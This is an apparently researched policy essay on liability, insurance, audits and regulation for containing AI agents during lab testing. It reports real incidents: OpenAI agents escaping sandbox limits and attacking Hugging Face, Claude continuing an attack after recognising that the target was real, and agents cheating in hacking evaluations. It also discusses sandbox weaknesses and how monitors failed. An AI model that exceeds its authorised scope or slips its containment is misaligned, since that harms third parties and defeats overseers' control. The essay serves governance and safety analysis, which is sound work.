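Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for work on defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Delangue later described the talks as good and said his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of his CNN interview. If the main victim of the best-known breach won't sue, labs have less reason to fear damages from smaller breaches.

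Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that OpenAI's agents hadn't attacked, sued the company in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation, and doesn't seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

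LASST must first show that it has the right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. It argues that the breach forced it to divert staff and money. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it used those resources to educate regulators and the public. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

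LASST must also show that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law, which applies to someone who accesses a system "knowingly and without permission". A newer California law prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, but this doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. Staff knew by June that agents had escaped their limits before, which helps LASST. OpenAI can reply that it thought its repairs had worked and that nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

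No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The complaint also lists attacks on Australian government websites and on RubyGems, a public software library, as evidence that OpenAI's agents will break out again. Any compensation claim by the Australian government would probably depend on Australian law, so a ruling for LASST in California wouldn't settle it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry, which it confirmed on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long and covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de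 Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

The inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, according to an unnamed source cited at second hand in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). That law could be a poor fit for test breaches, whose main victims aren't the labs' customers. A lab that had advertised its testing as secure might be more exposed. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that logs show AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own. If so, it would be easier to hold the companies responsible, but OpenAI's agents were following an instruction to solve the test while breaking the limits on how they could do it.

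The inquiry has become a business risk even without a ruling. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned in its application to list its shares that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

### Objections to liability

Liability may discourage labs from disclosing breaches. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the test, and Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The FTC's inquiry also covers METR, which had helped to investigate the July breach, so outside investigators may become more cautious too. Lawmakers could make disclosure compulsory and raise damages for breaches that labs conceal. Arnold and Llerena would also let labs combine and anonymise some reports, so that governments could learn from problems without punishing whoever found them. Labs have kept disclosing incidents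 so far. Anthropic reported its false tip to the Philadelphia police in October, after LASST had sued OpenAI and the FTC had confirmed its inquiry.

Courts may also act too late, since a case can take years while labs release new models every few months. Liability is meant to make a lab take care before anyone sues, because the lab expects to have to pay, but this works less well if the lab underestimates the danger. If the lab in the numerical example thought an unprotected round had a 1% chance of a breach instead of 10%, it would expect to pay only $1 million and wouldn't spend $5 million on containment, even under full liability. OpenAI may well have underestimated its risk in this way before July. A court order like the one LASST wants could take effect sooner, though in this case it would still follow a breach.

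Finally, liability may reduce useful testing. In the example, strict liability leads the lab to drop its fourth round, which is worth $6 million to the lab but costs $7 million including expected harm. If that round would also give the public $2 million of benefit, perhaps by revealing a dangerous ability before release, dropping it is a mistake. One remedy is to make labs liable for harm from released models as well, so that a lab that skips a test risks paying for harm from any danger the test would have found. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because rival labs and governments also learn from a lab's tests without paying for it.

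## Insurance

Liability does little to make a lab careful if the lab underestimates its chance of a breach. Insurance could correct this, because the insurer sets the premium from its own estimate of the risk, and the lab pays that premium before a breach occurs.

### How a premium can pay for containment

The insurer estimates how likely a breach is and how much it would have to pay. It sets a premium that covers the average payout, its running costs and a profit. Before agreeing to the policy, it inspects the lab's sandboxes, network limits and monitoring. It lowers the premium if these are good or the lab agrees to improve them, and refuses to cover the lab if they are bad enough. It can inspect again during the year and change the premium at renewal.

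Suppose a lab's tests have a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $100 million in damages. Containment costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%. An insurer that charges 25% more than its average annual payout would charge $12.5 million a year without containment and $2.5 million with it. The $10 million discount is twice the cost of containment.

The table shows how the choice looks to a lab that underestimates both chances tenfold, at 1% and 0.2%.

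| Lab's choice | Premium | Containment | Damages it expects to pay itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no containment | None | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| No insurance, containment | None | $5 million | $0.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Insurance, no containment | $12.5 million | None | None | $12.5 million |
| Insurance and containment | $2.5 million | $5 million | None | $7.5 million |

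Once insured, the lab saves $5 million a year by buying containment, even though it still thinks a breach is very unlikely. But it would rather buy neither insurance nor containment, because that seems to cost only $1 million. Trout notes that overconfident firms tend to buy less insurance than they should, so the labs that most need an insurer's opinion are the least likely to pay for it.

The discount also depends on how much compensation victims recover. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, so an insurer covering OpenAI's liability might have paid Hugging Face nothing and concluded that such breaches cost insurers little.

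### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a lab less careful because someone else will bear the loss, a problem called moral hazard. If the insurer in the example charged $12.5 million without inspecting, containment would cost the lab $5 million and save it nothing. An uninsured lab that knew the true risk would buy containment, because containment would reduce its expected damages by $8 million.

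A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive and works well for cheap precautions. Suppose checking whether test machines can reach the internet costs $10,000 and removes a 1% chance of a breach. A lab that knows this will run the check if its deductible is more than $1 million. Containment is harder to encourage this way because it costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a breach by eight percentage points. The deductible would have to exceed $62.5 million, leaving the insurer to cover little more than a third of the loss.

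Insurers also use exclusions, which are losses that a policy doesn't cover. An insurer could exclude breaches from any test run without live monitoring, so a lab that switched off its monitors would have to pay for the harm itself. The insurer would need reliable logs to establish afterwards whether the monitors had been running. Excluding all harm caused by AI would also prevent moral hazard, but the insurer would then have no reason to inspect the lab.

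Inspection can outweigh moral hazard. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them for possible discounts. They were already safer drivers, and became 30% safer. Pollution insurance has had mixed results. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for large accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

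### Does frontier AI suit insurers?

In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if firms would take too little care without it and insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good in AI by covering rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than customers. One of Trout's examples, published before the July breach, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

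Inspection is easier when there are few labs to insure, because an insurer can afford to send engineers to six labs but not to thousands of small businesses. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

Losses are also hard to spread across a small number of policyholders. If five labs each paid the $2.5 million annual premium in the example, the insurer would collect $125 million over ten years and expect one $100 million claim. If the claim came in the second year, the insurer would have collected only $25 million.

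Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. According to Trout, they usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning the risk from the claims that follow. This means they wait for an incident, just as the labs did. When a single claim could be enormous, waiting is too risky, so insurers usually stay out of the market.

Even a good record of claims would soon be out of date. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. They suggest that insurers use performance tests of AI systems in place of missing claims data. For containment, that could mean having a strong model try to escape from the lab's sandbox before the insurer sets a price.

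Losses may also come all at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses. Breaches of test environments are less likely to cause many claims at once, but one mistake by a shared contractor such as Irregular could affect every lab that an insurer covers.

The largest labs can pay for an ordinary breach themselves. Many big companies also own a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A lab's captive would be unlikely to challenge the lab's view of the risk, so a lab insured this way would lose most of the benefit of an outside inspector.

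An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing breaches or by helping the lab avoid liability for them. Uncertain law makes the second option more attractive, which is one reason Trout favours clearer and stricter liability. Insurers could probably inspect frontier labs well, but a voluntary market gives them little reason to do so.

### Nuclear power

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, and the government agreed to cover losses above the insurers' limits. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants it rates poorly.

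A 1992 review of actual reactor accidents found that insurers had estimated the risk of serious core damage more accurately than a government-commissioned report. A 1981 study cited by Trout calculated from premiums that insurers expected such damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, compared with once in 20,000 years in the government's report.

Good estimates and the operators' existing cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. There might have been more such accidents without ANI's inspections, but it is hard to know.

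After the accident, the operators realised that one careless company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, meaning that its policyholders own it. An operator must belong to INPO to buy cover from NEIL, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, though insurance wasn't the only reason it worked, because federal regulators could also take away a plant's licence.

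A 1975 amendment had already made every nuclear operator share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after the accident. The operators didn't create a mutual or an effective inspection body until after the Three Mile Island accident. Mandatory insurance and shared liability didn't stop this industry from waiting for an incident, so they may not stop AI labs either. Insurers of AI labs would also have a harder job than ANI, because AI models change much faster than reactors.

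### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, and it has mostly been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021 and then fell back. Trout attributes the jump mainly to the pandemic.

Insurers can make money this way without knowing which security measures work. They need to predict their total losses, and they can limit those losses by excluding the worst cases. Judging one company's security is harder, and attackers keep changing their methods, so a measure that prevented losses last year may not be worth paying for this year. A company can also buy security products without using them properly, as Angst and colleagues found in hospitals, and still list them on an insurer's questionnaire.

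Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who criticize relying on insurance to make AI safer, expect the same problem with AI. They think premiums will depend mostly on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. Trout replies that even a crude premium makes a risky activity more expensive, and that insurers can require precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use a second proof of identity at login. A crude premium might lead a lab to run fewer dangerous tests, but the lab wouldn't pay less for having a better sandbox.

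Cyber insurance can also stop people from learning from a breach. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that insurers help firms reduce liability by hiring lawyers who bury damning information. This saves the insurer money on one claim but leaves other companies exposed to the same weakness. If an insurer's lawyers had controlled OpenAI's investigation, the company might never have published its account of the shared login and missed alerts.

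Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that they pool data on incidents and near misses. Their model is the Closed Claims Project, which used malpractice claims to find safer ways of giving anaesthetics. A shared record would help most with containment if it also included escapes that harmed nobody, since these produce no claims.

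### What insurers cover in late 2026

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. The specialist insurer Mosaic won't cover risks from large language models, and one of its executives called the technology "too much of a black box" (Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*).

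Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, though the amounts can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

A few companies sell policies specifically for AI. The largest limit mentioned in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* is $50 million, from Munich Re, which would cover half the cost of the breach in the example. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the paper that the biggest labs would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, lack of supply is as much of a problem as overconfident labs. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in its application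 to list its shares that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

AI insurers often test a customer's system before they agree to cover it, so even a small policy can lead to some outside inspection. But these tests mostly measure how often a model makes errors, so they provide little information about the sandbox it runs in.

It is unclear whether any policy covers harm from an internal test. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype, which a lab may well not have declared. Insurers usually write cyber policies for break-ins by an intruder, so these policies may not pay when a company's own agent causes the harm. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and data theft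 may count as neither.

The victim of a test breach may have better cover than the lab, because the agent is an intruder in the victim's systems. After paying the claim, the victim's insurer could try to recover the money from the lab, even if the victim didn't want to sue.

### Making insurance compulsory

Trout proposes requiring the few frontier labs to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Labs couldn't use captive insurers, and insurers couldn't exclude the risks they normally avoid. Trout prefers this to a broad requirement for small policies, which insurers would spread over many companies without inspecting any closely.

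Nobody sells such a policy today. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that insurers would probably not offer cover above $500 million. Requiring insurance that labs couldn't buy would stop AI development, so Trout would encourage the labs to form a mutual like NEIL and threaten to make insurers create a pool like ANI if the labs didn't.

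Labs in a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to object to a rival's weak sandbox. But each would also have to show how it tests unreleased models to inspectors who partly answer to its competitors. A policy limited to catastrophes wouldn't pay for a breach like July's, but it might have helped prevent one, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake would want to inspect the same sandboxes and monitors.

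Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide billions in cover by 2030 if they cooperate, and suggest that governments cover losses too large for anyone else. This is how today's nuclear scheme works, with insurers covering about the first $500 million of an accident, the operators together covering about the next $13 billion, and the government coming after that. Because a government guarantee also creates moral hazard, they suggest charging labs for it or requiring better security in return. Trout and many other contributors to the paper work in insurance and have a commercial interest in a larger market.

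## Required standards, audits, incident reports and public funding

Governments can act even when no victim is willing to sue and no lab is willing to buy insurance. They can require labs to contain their tests, inspect labs and fine those that fall short, or they can pay part of the cost. By December 2026 they had published plenty of advice on secure testing environments, but their binding rules set no standard of containment and mostly required labs to disclose information.

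### When a fine changes behaviour

A firm that cares only about money obeys a rule when disobeying would cost it more. If *p* is the chance that a regulator catches and fines a lab, *F* is the fine and *C* is the cost of complying, the lab complies when

*pF* > *C*

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker made it standard to weigh the cost of obeying a law against the expected penalty for breaking it. Suppose the law requires containment that costs a lab $5 million a year, after subtracting the losses it saves the lab, and the fine for going without is $20 million. The lab will comply only if its chance of being fined in a given year is above 25%.

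A lab's chance of being fined for weak containment depends on how the regulator gets its information. Suppose a lab without containment has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and half of all breaches become public. A regulator that relies on the news has a 5% chance of fining the lab in a given year. If labs report every breach, that rises to 10%. A yearly audit with a 40% chance of noticing weak containment raises it much more, because an auditor can notice the problem in a year without a breach.

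| How the regulator finds out | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Smallest fine that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of breaches | 5% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Reports of every breach | 10% | $2 million | $50 million |
| Reports and a yearly audit | 46% | $9.2 million | $10.9 million |

A regulator could set a fine of more than $100 million instead of requiring audits, but a court might find the fine disproportionate, and a small contractor couldn't pay it. A lab that underestimates its chance of a breach would also underestimate its chance of being fined for one, but it is unlikely to overlook an audit.

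The fine needed also depends on what labs are fined for. If they are fined for every breach, and a lab with containment still has a 2% chance of one, containment reduces its chance of a fine by only eight percentage points. With full reporting, the fine would then have to exceed $62.5 million instead of $50 million. Fining labs for weak containment rather than for breaches avoids this increase, but the regulator has to be able to recognise weak containment.

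### What the current rules require

The table compares the main official documents. It leaves out Illinois's SB 315, which is similar to California's and New York's laws.

| Document | Binding? | Tests before release | Reporting | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Covered directly | Voluntary, including near misses | None | 16 October 2026 |
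| Australian guidance | No | Covered directly | No duty | None | 12 November 2026 |
| UK AISI proposals | No | Covered as part of development | No duty | None | 12 October 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Covered only by general promises of controls and audits | No legal duty | None | 29 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly, as internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
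| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Partly, as internal use | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly, for models bound for the EU market | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | Covered, including sandboxes | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own | July 2025 |

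The documents that cover test environments in the most detail carry no penalties. For a lab with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, so a chance of just under 1% of having to pay it would justify spending $5 million to avoid it. California's maximum for a single violation is less than $5 million, so it wouldn't justify that spending even if the lab were certain to pay.

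### The official advice

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote their ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) under an executive order reported by ExecutiveGov, so the practices concern "SI control incidents". In these incidents, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

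This definition covers far more than the state laws do, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It clearly fits the July breach, since nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Irregular's case is less clear, because Claude's instructions named a fictional company and Claude attacked a real one with the same name. But Claude continued after recognising that the target was real, so it probably exceeded its instructions.

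The most useful practices are those for restarting after a failure. According to the National Law Review, operators should rebuild from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If OpenAI had replayed the relay takeover before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, it might have noticed that its monitors for misbehaviour weren't running.

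Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* advises operators to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, unlike the login that OpenAI's agents shared.

Britain's AI Security Institute is at an earlier stage. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. It hopes to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements on developers.

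NIST is also still writing its general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or do harm without any attacker. It also plans to examine what AI operators should log. Lawmakers who wanted to require good containment now would therefore have little finished guidance to cite.

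Voluntary advice can still gain some legal and commercial force. According to the National Law Review, the ten practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether an AI developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. If courts adopt that benchmark, a lab that ignored the practices would find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

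### Gaps in the binding laws

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter version the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation.

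The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A report of a critical safety incident must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents without waiting for the lab to do so.

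These duties apply inside the lab before a model's release, but they leave three gaps. The first is the definition of an incident, which mostly requires physical injury or a catastrophe, so OpenAI might not have had to report the July breach. A lab can't raise the regulator's chance of detection by reporting an event that the law doesn't count as an incident.

Letting each lab write its own framework creates another gap. California can fine a developer for breaking its published promises, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. A promise of "appropriate isolation" is much harder to break than a promise to test every machine's internet connection before each run. Publication creates some pressure to promise more, because journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, but customers have shown little interest in the details of containment.

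The law applies to companies that train frontier models. Irregular and UK AISI, which don't train such models, ran the environments in which several of the 2026 incidents happened. A law about secure testing would be better if it covered both the developer and whoever runs the test.

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its duties for the most powerful general-purpose models also apply during development, and the code of practice lists sandboxes among the protections against a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. The code also calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. But it is doubtful whether the Act covers a model that no one plans to sell, such as the research prototype that did most of the damage in July.

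The European Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself, so it can find problems that a lab has not reported. The California office has much less power to do this.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Thallam suggests that Congress set up an incident-reporting regime, which fits his view that established security standards would have prevented the failures. If most escapes come from familiar mistakes, labs can learn what to check from one another's reports. Reports would still be useful if most escapes came from unknown flaws, but each lab might then fail in a way that no earlier report described.

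A reporting regime would help with containment only if it covered failures that did no harm. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had an incident to report in May, when its agents first reached the internet, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. An official who received the report might have asked why a relay with a known weakness still connected the sandboxes to the outside world.

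In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a similar plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, much depends on which organisations the rules cover and what counts as "frontier". Most frontier labs are American, so a British rule might be easier to apply to their British customers than to their test environments.

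The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. A supplier that hid a breach would presumably risk losing its contracts, which could be worth far more than California's $1 million fine. The bill wouldn't apply to labs that don't sell to the military.

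A rule that required a report for every minor breach of instructions would produce thousands of reports of little interest, which could overwhelm the people who read them. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The rule could instead cover only unauthorised contact with systems outside the test. That would have included the May escapes and the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, but not most ordinary cheating.

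The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has called for required isolation and independent investigations. An isolation rule would be easy to state and check, but taken literally, it would ban every test that needs some internet access. A compromise would make isolation the default and require a senior lab official to approve each exception in writing. UK AISI might have reversed its outdated decision to allow open internet access if someone had needed to sign it again for each new model.

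A Senate bill would place a looser, general duty of care on AI developers. The duty can cover new risks without a new law, and it doesn't write today's sandbox designs into statute. But a lab can't be sure what the duty requires until a court or regulator has decided, and an official who doesn't understand test environments may accept whatever the lab already does.

### What an auditor could check

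Auditors need a way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one, but TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* found almost no published method for scoring a single sandbox. Its author runs the software company Coder and has a commercial interest in the subject. The best candidate in the article was a March 2026 taxonomy that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including its network boundary, credential handling and record of the agent's actions.

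Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means the agent can ignore it. At 2, the agent can't bypass the limit from inside, but an operator could change it. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in place. At 4, the limit is built into the structure of the environment.

Scoring each layer of a sandbox is a big improvement on asking only whether a lab has one, but an average can hide a serious weakness. A sandbox that scored 4 on six layers and 1 on its network boundary would average about 3.6, although an agent could escape through the network. Auditors should therefore pay most attention to the weakest layer. A score for one sandbox also doesn't measure the security of a relay shared by hundreds of them, or whether anyone responds to alarms.

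Audits can also miss a fault because they look at only a sample. Suppose a contractor runs 100 test environments and one has an open internet connection. An auditor who inspects five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A short program that checks for an open connection before every run would almost certainly find it, and would cost much less. A standard could require this automatic check and leave the auditor to confirm that the lab runs it, keeps the results and doesn't run tests in an environment that fails.

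Some of the best audits would resemble attacks on a lab's controls. The NIST, NSA and CISA document tells operators to test their controls with people and AI models, but to use AI models only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. UK AISI's red team has already probed the internal monitors of frontier labs. A lab can't pass such a test by writing a good policy document, which is the main answer to the complaint that regulation rewards paperwork.

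### Who chooses the auditor

Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect how truthful the audit is. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited and chose and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

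The same three changes could work for AI labs, although a sandbox audit would be harder to verify than a measurement of chimney smoke, which a second inspector can repeat. Two competent engineers may disagree about whether a sandbox is secure. Few people are qualified to do these audits, so a regulator that assigned auditors at random might soon run out of good ones.

Two California bills deal with auditors. AB 1405 proposes a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury and property claims. That defence would give developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A certificate for a finished model wouldn't necessarily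 show how safely the developer had tested it.

The White House accord also relies on audits, and calls for an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord has no penalties, a bad audit report would influence a lab mainly through embarrassment and pressure from directors.

A lab can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that advanced models may cause harm before release through internal misuse, theft or the models' own actions. An internal auditor already has access to the systems and can check them every week. But the auditor's career depends on the lab, so internal auditing works best if the auditor reports to the board rather than to the executives whose tests might have to stop.

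Embedded evaluators are a compromise between the two. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who is present when a test starts can raise concerns about an open connection before it does harm, whereas the METR and Redwood investigators arrived at OpenAI after the breach.

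How much embedded evaluators can achieve will depend on the terms of their placement. They would need to see the test environments and logs as well as the finished model. They would also need a right to publish, or at least to tell a regulator, without the lab's consent. They would have little power if the lab could remove them when they became inconvenient. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they monitor may also grow sympathetic to those staff, so rotating the evaluators would help.

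### Do rules protect the large labs?

Every requirement has some fixed cost, which large firms can bear more easily. An audit that costs $2 million is 0.01% of sales for a lab with sales of $20 billion, but 4% for one with sales of $50 million. Large labs may therefore welcome rules that slow down smaller rivals.

Legislators have tried to protect start-ups by setting thresholds. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. But an escaped model is just as dangerous if its developer is small. A better threshold for containment would cover any organisation, whatever its size, that tests a model with strong hacking skills while its safeguards are off, and would exempt everyone else.

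Such a rule would still burden small evaluators and university researchers, who do some of the most independent testing. They are the strongest candidates for public funding to help cover the cost.

### Protecting labs that report

A lab that reports a breach gives the regulator evidence against itself. In the earlier example, the lab faces a $20 million fine for weak containment. If it stays silent about a breach, there is a 50% chance that the breach becomes public anyway, so it expects to pay $10 million. Reporting the breach means paying the full $20 million, so a lab that cares only about money will stay silent.

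One remedy is an extra penalty for concealment, which in this example would have to exceed $20 million. California's maximum is $1 million. Another remedy is to reduce the fine for labs that report. If a lab that reported paid only $8 million, reporting would cost less than concealment even without an extra penalty.

Leniency towards labs that report breaches weakens the incentive to build containment very little here. With a 10% chance of a breach, a lab that planned to stay silent would expect to pay $1 million a year, and one that planned to report and get the discount would expect to pay $0.8 million. Both sums are far below the $5 million cost of containment. The yearly audit provides most of the deterrence, because a 40% chance of paying the full $20 million is an expected cost of $8 million. A regulator can therefore be lenient towards labs that report if its audits are strict.

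Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI testing would protect a lab that reported an agent reaching the internet, but not one whose agent had stolen a company's data.

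American law also bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a claim for damages, so people have less reason to mislead the investigators. The same rule could apply to an independent body that investigated AI incidents. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove the cause with other evidence.

California offers weaker protection. It exempts incident reports, assessments of internal risk and reports by employees from public-records requests. However, the state may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A lab's report of a breach to the Office of Emergency Services could therefore reach an agency that wants to sue the lab.

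Confidentiality also means that other labs don't hear about faults they could fix, and customers can't reward a lab for having few incidents. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The summary may reveal broad patterns, but when a contractor's configuration is faulty, its other clients need to know within hours.

The American practices recommend fuller disclosure, with operators notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including companies whose systems it used only to reach its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. The practices don't address whether these documents could be used as evidence in court. The National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This advice is sensible for each company but is likely to make the reports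 less informative for everyone else.

The labs that disclosed incidents in 2026 without clear legal protection had reputations to protect and were under intense public attention. A less prominent contractor that finds an old fault can much more easily stay silent about it.

### Free tools and shared facilities

Governments can also reduce the cost of complying. If free tools cut the cost of containment from $5 million to $3 million, the smallest fine that would make labs comply, when combined with audits and incident reports, falls from $10.9 million to $6.5 million. More labs would also buy containment without any fine.

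UK AISI has given away much of what a tester needs. It released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024 and its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025. In June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook, which describes the system it had spent two years building. UK AISI says a single researcher can adopt one component, and an organisation starting from nothing can copy the whole design. A later tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide what to investigate closely.

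These tools help small evaluators most, because each one no longer has to design a sandbox alone. Users still have to pay for staff to respond to alarms and computing power for monitoring, and the tools can't shorten the delay to a lab's research. A flaw in a popular free tool could also affect everyone who uses it, though having many users may mean the flaw is found sooner.

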